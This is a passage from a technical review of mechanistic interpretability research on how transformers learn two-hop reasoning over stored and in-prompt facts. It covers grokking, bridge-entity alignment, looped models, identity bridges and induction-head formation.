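All of these swaps use layer 5, so they could miss a bridge entity that was in another layer earlier in training. Zhang and colleagues checked this with the logit lens. The bridge entity was still unclear at step 3,000. By step 100,000, while the model was learning Test-II, the layers already showed the same pattern as in the finished model, where from layer 6 upwards the second relation fades at the last position and the answer becomes more likely. These are only two earlier checkpoints, but Ye and colleagues found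 near-zero results at every layer during memorization, which makes a hidden bridge in another layer unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues take the swaps as evidence that generalization comes from consistent states. The OOD swaps support this much better than the ID swaps do. Between the rise of Test-II and the rise of Test-OI, the same upper layers answer the same training questions well with an ID version of Robert and much less well with an OOD version. The second lookup works, so the OOD state must be the problem. That state probably contains enough information about Robert, since Ye and colleagues found that the remaining layers could turn 98.6% of such states into the right name at that stage, so the problem seems to be its form.

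The early failures of ID swaps have no such comparison. At that point, the upper layers may have been unable to use any version of Robert. It would help to add a control that keeps Jennifer's own state and replaces only the state above "teacher". If the model still failed to answer Adam, it would be missing the second lookup.

### Passing on an answer and looking one up

Even with consistent states, the model fails on Test-IO and Test-OO, where the second fact is OOD. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to how the model processes single facts in training. When it reads "Robert, advisor", its lower layers have found Helen by layer 5, and the upper layers only need to carry that answer to the output. Training on single facts therefore doesn't train the upper layers to do the lookup that a two-hop question requires of them.

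If the upper layers only pass an answer on, their work should be simple. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting a single matrix $W$ that predicts the last layer's state at the final position from the state at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$h^{L} \approx W h^{\ell}$$

The prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect for single facts but considerably worse for two-hop questions, where predictions improved gradually in the layers above.

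The single-fact result is the informative one, because the poor fit on two-hop questions was expected. In a two-hop question, the state at the last position doesn't yet contain Robert at layer 5, so no function of that state alone, linear or not, could predict the answer well. The attention-blocking experiment had already shown that the information arrives later from another position.

Retraining the upper layers on OOD facts, with layer-5 states as input, is a stronger test because it changes what the model can do. The accuracy gains on Test-IO and Test-OO took only 7,750 steps and less than an hour, after 3.5 million steps and 263 hours of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues started from a model whose entity states were already consistent, which they considered a precondition. The speed of the gains suggests that by then the upper layers had a general way to combine an entity with a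 relation and lacked only the particular facts.

Feeding ordinary word vectors into the upper half of the model worked less well. The run that solved Test-IO this way cut Test-OI from over 80% to about 6%. Training the lower and upper halves separately on the single facts instead, and dropping those facts from normal training, brought Test-OI back up to 25% and Test-OO to 15%.

### Using the same layers twice

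Zhang and colleagues also built looped models, in which the top four layers have the same parameters as the bottom four, so the model needs only one copy of each fact. They trained two designs, one like GPT-2 and one like the newer Llama, on invented facts and on facts about real people from the Wikidata5M database.

| Design | Facts | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
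| GPT-2 | Invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama | Invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 | Wikidata5M | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama | Wikidata5M | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues give lower figures for the shared-parameter model, 80% on Test-OI and 60% on Test-OO, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Depth also matters, since a looped model with only four layers in total reached about 10% on Test-OO and trained unstably. Still, an ordinary transformer scores close to zero on Test-IO and Test-OO, so sharing parameters clearly removes most of the obstacle.

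Sharing parameters also forces the model to represent a bridge entity much as it represents a word in the input. Zhang and colleagues compared the layer-5 state for Robert in a two-hop question with the layer-1 state for Robert when the question names him. The cosine similarity was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. For the second relation, the similarities were 0.31 and 0.85. The ordinary model still answers Test-II perfectly despite the near-zero similarity, because its upper layers have their own parameters and can learn to use whatever representation layer 5 produces.

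The looped models of Kohli and colleagues went through stages similar to those Ye and colleagues describe, except that the last stage included questions made entirely from OOD facts. A four-layer block learned these questions only after it was almost perfect on Test-II. This took about 7,000 passes through the data when the block was applied twice and 2,000 when it was applied four times. During memorization, the bridge entity was not reliably readable in the block applied twice, so early readability may depend on the architecture as well as the training data.

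### Changing only the form of the bridge entity

Most of this evidence comes from alignment and accuracy changing together during training, so some other change could cause both. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead changed only the alignment in a fully trained model.

A looped model, which applies the same block twice, was trained on data with two separate groups of 500 entities. It saw single facts about both groups but two-hop questions about only the first. It reached 71.1% accuracy on unseen two-hop questions about the first group and 8.3% on the second. After the first loop, the output layer gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1 in both groups. The second loop used the same parameters as the first, so it had access to every fact it needed. The only obvious remaining explanation for the gap was the form of the bridge state, which had a cosine similarity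 of only about 0.3 with the entity's word vector.

Fu and colleagues then mixed the word vector into the state between the two loops, without any further training:

$$h \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}(w_b)$$

Here $h$ is the state above the first relation, $w_b$ is the word vector of the entity that the output layer decodes from it, and $\alpha$ sets the proportions of the two. Accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and accuracy on both groups was close to 100% with $\alpha$ around 0.5.

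This is the best evidence that alignment can cause generalization, because changing how the model represented the entity was enough to produce it. The parameters and the stored facts stayed the same, and the first loop had already identified the right entity.

However, this evidence comes from looped models, whose second loop has learned to read word vectors. In an ordinary transformer, the bridge entity is useful in whatever form the upper layers have learned to read. The OOD swaps are the closest to a causal test of this, and they show that the wrong form of Robert can make the model fail a question it otherwise answers correctly. It is still unclear whether a change in form caused the initial rise of Test-II, because the second lookup was forming at the same time.

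Cosine similarity is also a crude guide to whether a state will work. In the looped model of Fu and colleagues, average similarity was only slightly higher for the first group than for the second (0.327 and 0.266), but accuracy was far higher (71.1% and 8.3%). The amount of training data probably matters as well. Fu and colleagues used 2 two-hop questions per ID fact, compared with 7.2 for Zhang and colleagues, which may partly explain why the plain looped model of Fu and colleagues did so much worse on OOD facts.

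Fu and colleagues then built the correction into the architecture, so that every loop passes on both the state and a mixture of word vectors read from it. They tracked this model's answers after the first and second loops throughout training. Early on, the first loop alone gave the right answer to nearly all the two-hop training questions, which it could only have done from memory. Around epoch 500, that accuracy fell sharply towards zero, and accuracy on unseen questions jumped in both groups. The model stopped producing memorized answers in the first loop at about the time it began to use that loop to find the bridge entity for the second.

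## When accuracy and the internal mechanism change at different times

In Fu and colleagues' looped model, accuracy on unseen questions jumped at about the time the first loop stopped giving memorized answers. If accuracy and mechanism always changed together, researchers could tell when a circuit formed from the accuracy curve alone, which takes far less compute than patching every layer of every checkpoint.

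Accuracy can also stay flat while a model gradually improves. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question, but accuracy stays at zero because a wrong answer remains slightly more probable. Measuring probabilities would reveal that progress, but it would not show whether the model reached the right answers through an unexpected mechanism, or changed its mechanism without changing its answers.

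### Readable bridge entities first, stable answers later

He and colleagues trained a transformer that shares parameters between layers, using 38,000 ID facts, 2,000 OOD facts and φ = 18. They tested it on questions that combine two OOD facts (Test-OO) and used the logit lens to check whether the middle layers contained the correct bridge entity.

The model had fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge entity became consistently readable inside the model on Test-OO questions. The answers to these questions stabilized only after 1 million steps, so using the accuracy curve to date the first hop would place it about 700,000 steps too late.

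When a model appears to generalize depends on the test set. At φ = 18, the ordinary transformer of Wang, Yue and colleagues could answer unseen ID questions before it had finished fitting its training data. The long delay here is therefore mostly in answering questions about OOD facts.

### Delayed generalization without a readable bridge

He and colleagues then added two-hop training questions that contained OOD facts. The Test-OO question about the advisor of Lisa's instructor combines two OOD facts, that Lisa's instructor is Robert and that Robert's advisor is Helen. One training mix used OOD facts only as second hops, as in "the advisor of Jennifer's instructor". Another also used them as first hops, as in "the teacher of Lisa's instructor". Every added question paired one OOD fact with one ID fact, so the model was never trained on the Test-OO questions.

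| OOD facts in two-hop training questions | Accuracy on Test-OO | Bridge entity in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stable after 1 million steps | Readable by about step 300,000 |
| As second hops only | Rises after a long delay | Not recovered |
| As first and second hops | Learned within 300,000 steps | Recovered for every correct answer |

When out-of-distribution (OOD) facts appear only as second hops, the model's accuracy curve looks like ordinary grokking, but the model doesn't seem to contain the expected circuit. He et al. call this model "fake grokked".

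The dataset links entities at random, and the training data connects Lisa's instructor with Helen only through his identity as Robert. High accuracy on such questions therefore means that Robert's identity must have played a part, either during training or when the model answers. The model might represent him in a form that the logit lens can't decode, as happened when Ye and colleagues removed the ID single facts from training. Alternatively, training might have built a direct link from Lisa's fact to Helen into the parameters, so that the model doesn't need to find Robert when it answers. The logit lens can't distinguish these possibilities.

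The models also differed in how well they used new facts. He and colleagues fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts about existing entities, together with 8,000 old ID facts and the two-hop questions that those old facts could answer. The naturally grokked model could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately, but it failed when the new fact was the second hop, even though it had found the right bridge entity. The "fake grokked" model memorized the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones. This fits a direct link slightly better than a hidden Robert, because training would not yet have built such links for new facts.

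The failure on new second hops is surprising for a model with shared parameters. Evidently, sharing parameters doesn't guarantee that the model can use every fact it can recall.

Fine-tuned pretrained models can have the opposite problem. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), models stated an updated first-hop fact correctly, but the second hop often still used the old entity. At layer 24, the bridge state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the update and only 38% after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5, inserting the original model's representation of the new entity raised accuracy on 213 such questions from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second hop was intact in many cases. Unlike the new facts in He and colleagues' study, these updates conflicted with an old fact about the same subject and relation.

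### Does grokking only add facts to an existing path?

He and colleagues conclude that grokking doesn't create a new way of reasoning. In their account, the model establishes a path for in-distribution facts early in training, then gradually connects the out-of-distribution facts to it over a long period.

The model trained on out-of-distribution (OOD) facts in both positions ends up with the same readable bridge entities as the naturally grokked model, and transfers to new facts equally well. However, once a fact has appeared in both positions, it is no longer OOD in any useful sense, so fast learning is to be expected. The comparison suggests that the two models finish in a similar state, but they may have reached it in different ways.

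The larger problem is that the evidence for the path comes from the logit lens, which can show a bridge entity before the model can use it, as Ye and colleagues found during memorization. The order in which entities become readable can also mislead. In the pretrained models of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), the final answer was often readable at the last token by the layer where the bridge entity became readable at the subject. If the models simply looked up one entity after the other, the bridge entity should have appeared first.

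Causal tests on similar models support the existence of the path. Kohli and colleagues corrupted the subject and first relation of a two-hop question, then restored the original state at the first relation's position, one depth at a time. In their shared-parameter model, restoring the state at any layer of the first loop affected the answer to OOD questions. In a model that Kohli and colleagues had trained on longer chains, Massoli and colleagues replaced the representation of a bridge entity with one from a question that reached the same entity through a different relation. The answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

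These tests used finished models, so they can't show what was missing between steps 300,000 and 1 million, when Robert was readable but the answers weren't yet reliable. Researchers could investigate this by running Zhang and colleagues' swap test at step 300,000, replacing the version of Robert that comes from Lisa's fact with the version from Jennifer's. If the model then answered Helen, the form of the OOD state would have been the obstacle, as He and colleagues' account predicts for the first hop. If the model still failed, it probably couldn't yet use Robert's advisor as a second hop.

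### The identity bridge: a chain completed during training

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) show in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* how a model could answer correctly without looking up the bridge entity. In their main experiments, they train models on single facts but no two-hop questions, so every two-hop test question is out of distribution.

Ordinary single-fact training doesn't require the model to treat "Robert" the same way as an input and as an output. To test whether the model does so, Lin and colleagues replaced the state above "Robert" in "Robert, teacher" with the state above "instructor" in "Jennifer, instructor". The model did not produce "Adam".

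For each bridge entity, they then added an identity bridge, a training example whose input and target are the same, such as "Robert → Robert". In their simplest dataset, where each subject has only one first-hop relation, accuracy on two-hop questions rose to nearly 100%. This worked in GPT-2 and in 12-layer models with the LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma architectures. When Lin and colleagues removed or mislabelled some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion left intact. Each example therefore seems to help only with its own entity, without teaching the model a general rule.

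The identity bridge also worked in a one-layer model that can't perform two lookups in sequence. This model adds up the vectors of all the input words and multiplies the result by one output matrix:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_s) = \left( \sum_{t=1}^{s} E_{x_t} \right) W_{\text{out}}$$

Each word therefore adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible output, whatever the other words are. One of the solutions that Lin and colleagues construct in their proof gives these scores for the Jennifer question, leaving out terms that become negligible when there are many entities:

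| Input word | Robert | Other bridge entities | Adam | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| instructor | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| teacher | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | −0.5 | **1** | 0.5 |

Given only "Jennifer, instructor", the model scores Robert 1.5 and Adam 0, so it also gets the single fact right. The relation words determine only the type of entity the model should output. Adam beats the other answers because the word "Jennifer" adds 0.5 to his score, although no training example mentions both names.

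That 0.5 arises because gradient descent shares structure between tasks. The identity example "Robert → Robert" and the example "Robert, teacher → Adam" make the vector for "Robert" favour both outputs. Jennifer's vector also has to favour Robert. Gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions, which reuse the same few directions for many examples, so Jennifer's vector comes to favour Adam too. Lin and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about the form of the solution, the model therefore answers every two-hop question correctly when there are enough entities. Without the identity examples, it answers every one incorrectly.

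Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, explain the identity bridge as a kind of analogy. "Jennifer, instructor" and "Robert" lead to the same output, so training gives them similar internal vectors, and whatever the model learns about Robert then transfers to Jennifer. They prove that this transfer occurs in a simplified one-block transformer. In their analysis, training in stages works only if the model learns which inputs are alike before it learns the fact to transfer. In the opposite order, the model can fit all its training examples and still fail to generalize, so accuracy on single facts doesn't show whether the connection has formed.

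The direct link is enough in the simplest dataset because Jennifer has only one possible two-hop answer. With nine first-hop relations, she has nine. A model that just adds up the scores can favour all nine, but has little information about which one goes with "instructor". Guessing among them would give an accuracy of about 11%.

Accuracy fell in every model type as the number of relations rose from one to nine. It declined together in standard GPT-2 and the one-layer model, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the two models use the same shortcut. Similar accuracy curves are weak evidence of a similar mechanism, as the "fake grokked" model illustrates. Output scores are more direct evidence, and GPT-2's had the same pattern as the one-layer model's, but this comparison covered only the simplest dataset.

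Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts and gave them prompts that omitted the first relation, such as asking where a novel was born instead of where its author was born. Fine-tuning still raised the probability of the two-hop answer, but only slightly for questions that the models continued to get wrong. This is consistent with a direct link from subject to answer, although a model that looks up the author might also produce this result by filling in the missing relation.

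Smaller initial parameters or stronger weight decay greatly improved GPT-2's accuracy on the harder datasets. The states for "Jennifer, instructor" also moved closer to those for "Robert", which suggests the model was doing something more like two lookups. Lin and colleagues write that this alignment came before generalization, but also that accuracy rose as alignment increased. They compare only two points in training, so the order remains uncertain.

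### From using a written step to ignoring it

The mechanism can also change while accuracy stays the same. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with one written intermediate step. For example:

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

The last number is 96 because −1 is the same as 96 modulo 97. A model can compute the answer from the written step in one operation, or from the original expression in two. Only this experiment puts the intermediate result in the text.

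Wang, Alazali and Zhong added errors to the training data to tell the two methods apart. In their main experiment, they replaced a number in the original expression with a random one in 1% of examples, and did the same to the first number of the written step in 10%. They kept the correct answer to the error-free expression. If the written step became "40 − 19", a model that used it would answer 21, while a model that used the original expression would answer 96.

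Tests every 1,000 training steps used 1,000 held-out examples. Each test used KL divergence, which is smaller when two probability distributions are more alike, to compare the model's answer probabilities with three patterns: certainty about the answer to the written step, certainty about the answer to the original expression, and equal probability for all 97 numbers. The comparison with equal probability included only examples where the written step and the original expression gave different answers.

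Another test replaced the first number in the model's written step with a random one and measured the share of cases in which the model's top answer stayed the same. A share near 0 means the answer depends on the written step, and a share near 1 means it doesn't. This is a causal test, like patching, but it changes the text instead of an internal state.

The three-layer model learned the format of the examples within about 1,000 steps and then went through three phases:

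| Phase | What determines the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | The written step | About 90% |
| Mixed | Both, with a nearly uniform guess when they disagree | Still about 90% |
| Skip-step | The original expression | About 99% |

Accuracy stays flat in the mixed phase because the model changes its behaviour only on examples it was already getting wrong. On those examples, it previously followed the wrong written step. Now it guesses almost at random among 97 numbers, which is rarely correct.

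The training loss falls because being unsure adds much less loss than being confidently wrong. If we ignore the rarer errors in the original expression, a model that gives the written step's answer the appropriate 90% probability would have an average loss of about 0.78. In the mixed phase, the loss could fall to about 0.46, since the model would be nearly certain on 90% of examples and guess on the other 10%. Wang, Alazali and Zhong found that most of the sharp drops in loss matched phase changes.

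Even the loss doesn't always reveal such a change. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) found that in transformers and other networks trained on modular addition, internal features could keep developing while the training loss stayed relatively flat. Once a model gets every training example right, the training loss measures only its confidence in those answers.

When the training data contains no errors, accuracy can't distinguish the methods, because both always give the right answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong found that models trained on such data relied on the written step. When they swapped the positions of the two expressions, the model still relied on "18 − 19", although it now came first. The early preference is therefore for the easier calculation, regardless of its position.

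"Skip-step" describes how the model treats the written text, but the model may still do both operations internally. There are about 1.83 million possible original expressions, and 2 million random training examples would leave about a third of them unseen, so a model that had only memorized expressions could not reach 99% accuracy on new random ones. The last phase may therefore resemble the hidden two-hop reasoning in the earlier experiments, but changing the text can't show whether the model computes 18 on the way to 96.

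The phases also began at different times across three training sets drawn from the same distribution, and some runs ended in different phases. A five-layer model passed quickly through the stepwise and mixed phases. Between steps 5,000 and 10,000, the share of answers that stayed the same when a written step was changed fell sharply and returned to 1, so checkpoints 10,000 steps apart could have missed this drop. The separate phases became visible again when Wang, Alazali and Zhong made the task harder by increasing the modulus to 113.

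## Two-hop reasoning over facts given in the prompt

Most of the models discussed so far had to store facts in their parameters before they could combine them. The prompt can supply the facts instead, as in "Jennifer's instructor is Robert. Robert's teacher is Adam. Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" The model then has to pick the relevant facts out of the prompt and link them. Only attention moves information between positions, so the circuits for this task consist mainly of attention heads.

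The simplest such circuit is the induction head, which handles one hop. If the prompt contains "Jennifer Robert" and later "Jennifer" again, an induction head predicts "Robert". Despite its name, it needs two attention heads in different layers. The lower head copies the previous token into each position, so the state at "Robert" also contains "Jennifer". At the second "Jennifer", the higher head attends to the position with this copy and retrieves "Robert" from it.

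### Five chains in one prompt

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied the two-hop version. Each of their prompts contains five unrelated chains, and each chain consists of two pairs of tokens. With only two chains, and dots added for readability, a prompt would look like this:

Jennifer Robert · Gavin Victor · Robert Adam · Victor Nora · Jennifer

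The correct answer is Adam. Each pair links one name to the next without a relation word. The first pair of a chain always comes before the second, but pairs from other chains can appear between them. The tokens get new roles in every prompt, so the model can't learn a lasting fact such as "Robert leads to Adam". The researchers also generated new prompts at every training step, so grokking can't arise because there is no fixed training set to memorize.

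A transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer was trained for 10,000 steps. Skipping all the MLPs at different stages of training barely changed its accuracy, so the model relied almost entirely on attention throughout.

By about step 400, the model gave roughly equal probability to the final name in each of the five chains. It had learned which names could be answers, but not which one answered the query. Guessing evenly among all 30 tokens gives a loss of ln 30, or about 3.4, while guessing evenly among the five final names gives ln 5, or about 1.6, so the model could remove about half of its initial loss without following any chain. Around step 800, its accuracy jumped and was soon almost perfect.

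### From guessing to looking up

To guess among the endings, the model has to distinguish Adam from Robert. Both appear as the second name of a pair, but only Robert also appears later as a first name. In layer 3, the last token attends equally to all the second names and adds up their contributions. Each second name raises its own score and lowers the scores of the first names that came before it. "Jennifer Robert" raises Robert's score, but Adam and Nora then lower it because they come after "Robert" has appeared as a first name. Adam's score isn't lowered in this way because Adam never appears as a first name.

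Guo and colleagues confirmed this by applying the logit lens to what the chain endings contribute in layer 3. At step 400, an ending raised its own logit by 7.14 and lowered those of bridge entities earlier in the prompt by 1.55. It had almost no effect on bridge entities that came later, so which names the model suppressed depended on the prompt. By step 2,000, after accuracy had jumped, the reduction had grown to 4.80, so at least part of the guessing mechanism remained even though the model no longer needed to guess.

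The attention patterns changed much more:

| Layer | Guessing, around step 400 | Sequential lookup, step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disputed (see below) | Each second name copies the first name of its pair |
| 2 | Each second name attends equally to all earlier first names | The final "Jennifer" attends to "Robert", which holds a copy of "Jennifer" |
| 3 | The final "Jennifer" attends equally to all second names | The final "Jennifer", which now also holds "Robert", attends to "Adam", which holds a copy of "Robert" |

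The study's main text describes layer 1 as copying the first name of each pair in both phases, but its appendix says that layer 1 attends evenly to all earlier tokens at step 400. If layer 1 was already copying names before the jump, the jump added only the two lookups; otherwise, all three layers changed at about the same time.

Earlier theoretical work proposed another circuit, in which Adam's position receives "Jennifer" by way of "Robert" in layer 2, and the query then finds Adam directly in layer 3. Like the construction by Wang, Nichani and colleagues, this method needs far fewer layers than sequential lookup for long chains. The trained model used sequential lookup, but this gives little evidence about which method training would produce for longer chains, because both need three layers for two hops.

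Most of this evidence comes from attention maps and the logit lens, which don't show when each lookup could first affect the answer. One could test the second lookup separately by writing "Robert" into the final state after layer 2 at early checkpoints. If layer 3 then retrieved "Adam" before step 800, the second hop would have worked before the first could supply its input.

### A model with three parameters

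To see whether sequential lookup could produce the jump by itself, Guo and colleagues reduced the circuit to three numbers. Copying in layer 1 has strength $\alpha$, the lookup of Robert in layer 2 has strength $\beta$, and the lookup of Adam in layer 3 has strength $\gamma$. If the right position has a score of $u$ and competes with $M$ positions that score zero, its share of the attention is

$$S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}$$

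With $N$ set by the length of the prompt and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, the three attention weights and the loss are

$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \quad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \quad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N), \quad \mathcal{L} = -\log S(30\,w_3, V)$$

The lookup of Robert depends on $w_1$ because the model finds "Robert" through the copy of "Jennifer". The lookup of Adam depends on both $w_1$ and $w_2$ because it requires "Robert" in the final state and a copy of "Robert" at Adam's position.

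When all three parameters are zero and $N = 23$, for example, $w_1$ is about 0.04 and $w_2$ is about 0.02. Raising $\gamma$ by 1 then adds less than 0.001 to the score of Adam's position. Once the copying and the first lookup work, the same increase adds almost 1. Conversely, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do not affect the loss while $\gamma$ is zero.

In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps of gradient descent. Then all three parameters rose sharply together and the loss collapsed. The reduced model reproduced the transformer's sudden jump but not the gradual improvement before it.

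The researchers conclude that guessing causes the slow early phase and sequential lookup causes the jump. The simulation supports the claim about lookup well, because the jump occurred without guessing. The claim about guessing is nearly true by construction, since the reduced model cannot guess. The simulation also doesn't show whether guessing helps or delays the lookup circuit in the real transformer. For one hop, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) made a more direct comparison. It described a small transformer with 19 parameters, three of which form the induction head. Training only those three produced very similar dynamics, and the head formed slightly faster.

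Guo and colleagues also tested Llama2-7B, an older pretrained model, on short texts about invented people and places. Adding one distracting chain halved the probability of the correct answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, the model handled up to five chains in total. They suggest that Llama2-7B's pretraining had ended just before the same jump, but two models can make similar guesses through different mechanisms, and they didn't trace the circuit in Llama2-7B. Not all language models at the time had this limit. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, found that large models could follow chains of up to five equations almost perfectly, with other chains interleaved and without writing out intermediate steps.

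### Hops that appear one at a time

Muşat also trained small transformers on longer chains, and the hops formed in sequence. The clearest example is a 24-layer attention-only model trained to predict every name along a four-hop chain, not just the last one. Muşat saved a checkpoint every 80 steps and dated each connection by when its average attention first exceeded 0.5.

An induction head appeared abruptly after about 3,600 steps and provided the first hop. A head for the second hop appeared soon afterwards and reused the induction head. The third and fourth hops then built on the earlier ones, and the fourth appeared much later than the third.

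The intermediate targets seem to have been essential. Muşat trained 64 models with one to eight layers to predict only the end of a three-hop chain, and none of them learned the task. In another 64 runs, on five-hop chains with all the intermediate targets, the error always fell first for the first hop, then for the second, and so on. These targets were present from the start, so the training schedule didn't impose the order. With them, learning the first hop lowered the loss even before the model could use the result.

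In Guo and colleagues' model, by contrast, finding Robert reduced the loss only if the model could also find Adam, which may be why its lookups seem to have formed together. But easier targets don't always make the steps form in sequence, as Urrutia and colleagues showed with letter puzzles.

### Circuit units and competition between seeds

A later study by Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, describes such circuits in finer detail. It covers k-hop induction, in which the model follows k pairs in the prompt. Let $(a_i, b_i)$ be the pair used at hop $i$ and $q$ the last token of the prompt. Then

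$$q = a_1, \quad b_1 = a_2, \quad \dots, \quad b_{k-1} = a_k, \quad \text{and the answer is } b_k$$

Guo and colleagues use a two-hop induction task with a fixed order of pairs. When k = 1, the task is ordinary induction.

Musat and colleagues proved that, in simplified attention-only models, training can stay within a small set of directions in parameter space. Each direction corresponds to one simple action, such as "attend to the previous token". They call these actions circuit units.

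The experiment on competition used only one hop. A three-layer model with one head per layer was given four pairs of tokens and had to complete a fifth. An induction head can use any two of the three layers, which gives three possible circuits built from seven units. The three-parameter model uses some of the same letters, but in this experiment $\gamma$ is part of the output, not a second hop.

| Unit | Action | Layers of the circuits that use it |
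|---|---|---|
| α | Layer 1 copies the previous token | 1–2 and 1–3 |
| α′ | Layer 2 copies the previous token | 2–3 |
| β | Layer 2 matches the current token with layer 1's copies | 1–2 |
| β′ | Layer 3 matches the current token with layer 1's copies | 1–3 |
| β″ | Layer 3 matches the current token with layer 2's copies | 2–3 |
| γ | The output reads the token found by layer 2 | 1–2 |
| γ′ | The output reads the token found by layer 3 | 1–3 and 2–3 |

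The researchers plotted all seven units over training for 12 random seeds. The units of the winning circuit grow together: α, β and γ in one case; α, β′ and γ′ in another; and α′, β″ and γ′ in the third. A related two-layer experiment suggests why. Removing any one of α, β and γ from the trained model cut accuracy on new pairs from about 75% to 5% or less.

To find out what determines which circuit wins, they trained several thousand more models, varying the initial strengths of β and β″ and setting all other units to zero. They then kept one circuit at a time and checked which gave the lowest loss.

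A large initial β″ favoured the 2–3 circuit, which contains it. But a larger β seemed to help the 1–3 circuit, even though β isn't part of it. The 1–2 circuit seemed to need both a large β and a large β″, although it contains only β. Musat and colleagues suggest that β″ strengthens the 2–3 circuit, which then suppresses the 1–3 circuit and allows the 1–2 circuit to form. The boundary between the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits was gradual because they share α and can cooperate, but their boundaries with the 2–3 circuit were sharp. A small difference at the start of training could therefore change which layers carried out the lookup.

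After each training step in these runs, the researchers removed everything except the seven units, so an ordinary transformer might have more ways to resolve the competition. Still, the location of induction heads also varies in language models with many more heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) started three training runs from the same randomly initialized transformer layers but changed the token embeddings, the data order and the tokenizer. The three models had no induction head in common among 144 heads.

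### A two-hop circuit that works backwards

Musat and colleagues studied two hops in a separate experiment with five-layer models. They analysed only the finished circuits, so this experiment says nothing about which hop formed first. The training targets included both the first-hop and the second-hop answers, and the pairs came in the opposite order from those of Guo and colleagues:

Robert Adam · Jennifer Robert · Jennifer

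One of the two recovered circuits uses layers 1 to 3. Its units imply that layer 1 copies the previous token and layer 2 then finds Adam at the second "Robert". At the final "Jennifer", layer 3 finds that "Robert" and takes Adam from it. The model therefore looks up Robert's successor, which is the second hop, in an earlier layer than Jennifer's.

This can't happen in Guo and colleagues' prompts, because "Robert Adam" comes after "Jennifer Robert" and the causal mask hides it from the earlier tokens. It also can't happen in the earlier experiments on stored facts, because the question never names Robert. When the facts are in the prompt, a lookup in a higher layer isn't necessarily a later step in the chain.

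The circuit has four essential units and one that the researchers call "aiding". It reached 84% accuracy with all five units and 72% without the aiding unit, compared with 91% for the whole model. In the other circuit, removing three aiding units cut accuracy from 92% to 59%. Aiding units that form after a hop's main parts are in place could therefore keep increasing its measured effect.

### Which timing results apply to stored facts

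The explanation for a joint jump is the one that best carries over to the four-hop questions of Yao and colleagues, because there too the model is rewarded only for completing the whole chain. The three-parameter model shows that parts can improve together when each is useless without the others, but it doesn't show that this happened in the four-hop model.

The late second hop that Wang, Yue and colleagues found doesn't apply to the prompt task, because it depended on storing a second copy of each fact. In the prompt task, the model uses the same copying in layer 1 for both lookups, and this copying works for any names, so there is no second set of facts to learn. There is also no distinction between ID and OOD facts, because every prompt contains new ones. The bridge entity is a word in the prompt, so the model can copy it in a form that later layers can already match.

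The role of intermediate targets is less certain. They were decisive in Muşat's experiments, but mixing in shorter questions barely helped Yao and colleagues' models in the larger population. Learning a shorter chain in that setting also requires storing thousands of facts, and a general copying mechanism can't replace this storage.

The number of training steps doesn't carry over either. The prompt model began following chains after about 800 steps, while the two-hop model of Wang, Yue and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands to answer unseen questions reliably. This is partly because the prompt model couldn't memorize its answers. Musat and colleagues showed that when some pairs stay the same across prompts, memorization slows the formation of an induction head. The model learns those pairs first, and the gradient for the induction head then shrinks roughly in proportion to the share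 of questions that memorized pairs can't answer. For example, if memorized pairs answer 90% of the questions, the head gets about a tenth of the gradient.

In the stored-fact experiments, very little of this gradient should remain once the model has memorized its training questions, so the change would have to come from other pressures, such as weight decay. When the two kinds of circuit are closely matched, the random seed can determine which one forms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that, near the boundary between memorizing and generalizing, almost every run either developed an induction head or memorized.

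## Checkpoints of large pretrained language models

Multi-hop circuits are harder to study in models trained on ordinary text than in models trained on invented facts or puzzles. Researchers rarely know which facts appeared together in the ordinary text, so they often can't tell whether a model may have learned the answer to a two-hop question directly. Most developers also release only the finished model. Pythia, OLMo and Apertus are exceptions, because their developers published the training data and checkpoints from throughout training.

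No published study appears to have patched bridge entities at successive checkpoints of a model like these. Existing work covers only parts of that experiment:

| Type of study | Follows training | Looks inside the model | Uses multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at successive checkpoints | Yes | No | Yes |
| Circuits at successive checkpoints | Yes | Yes | No |
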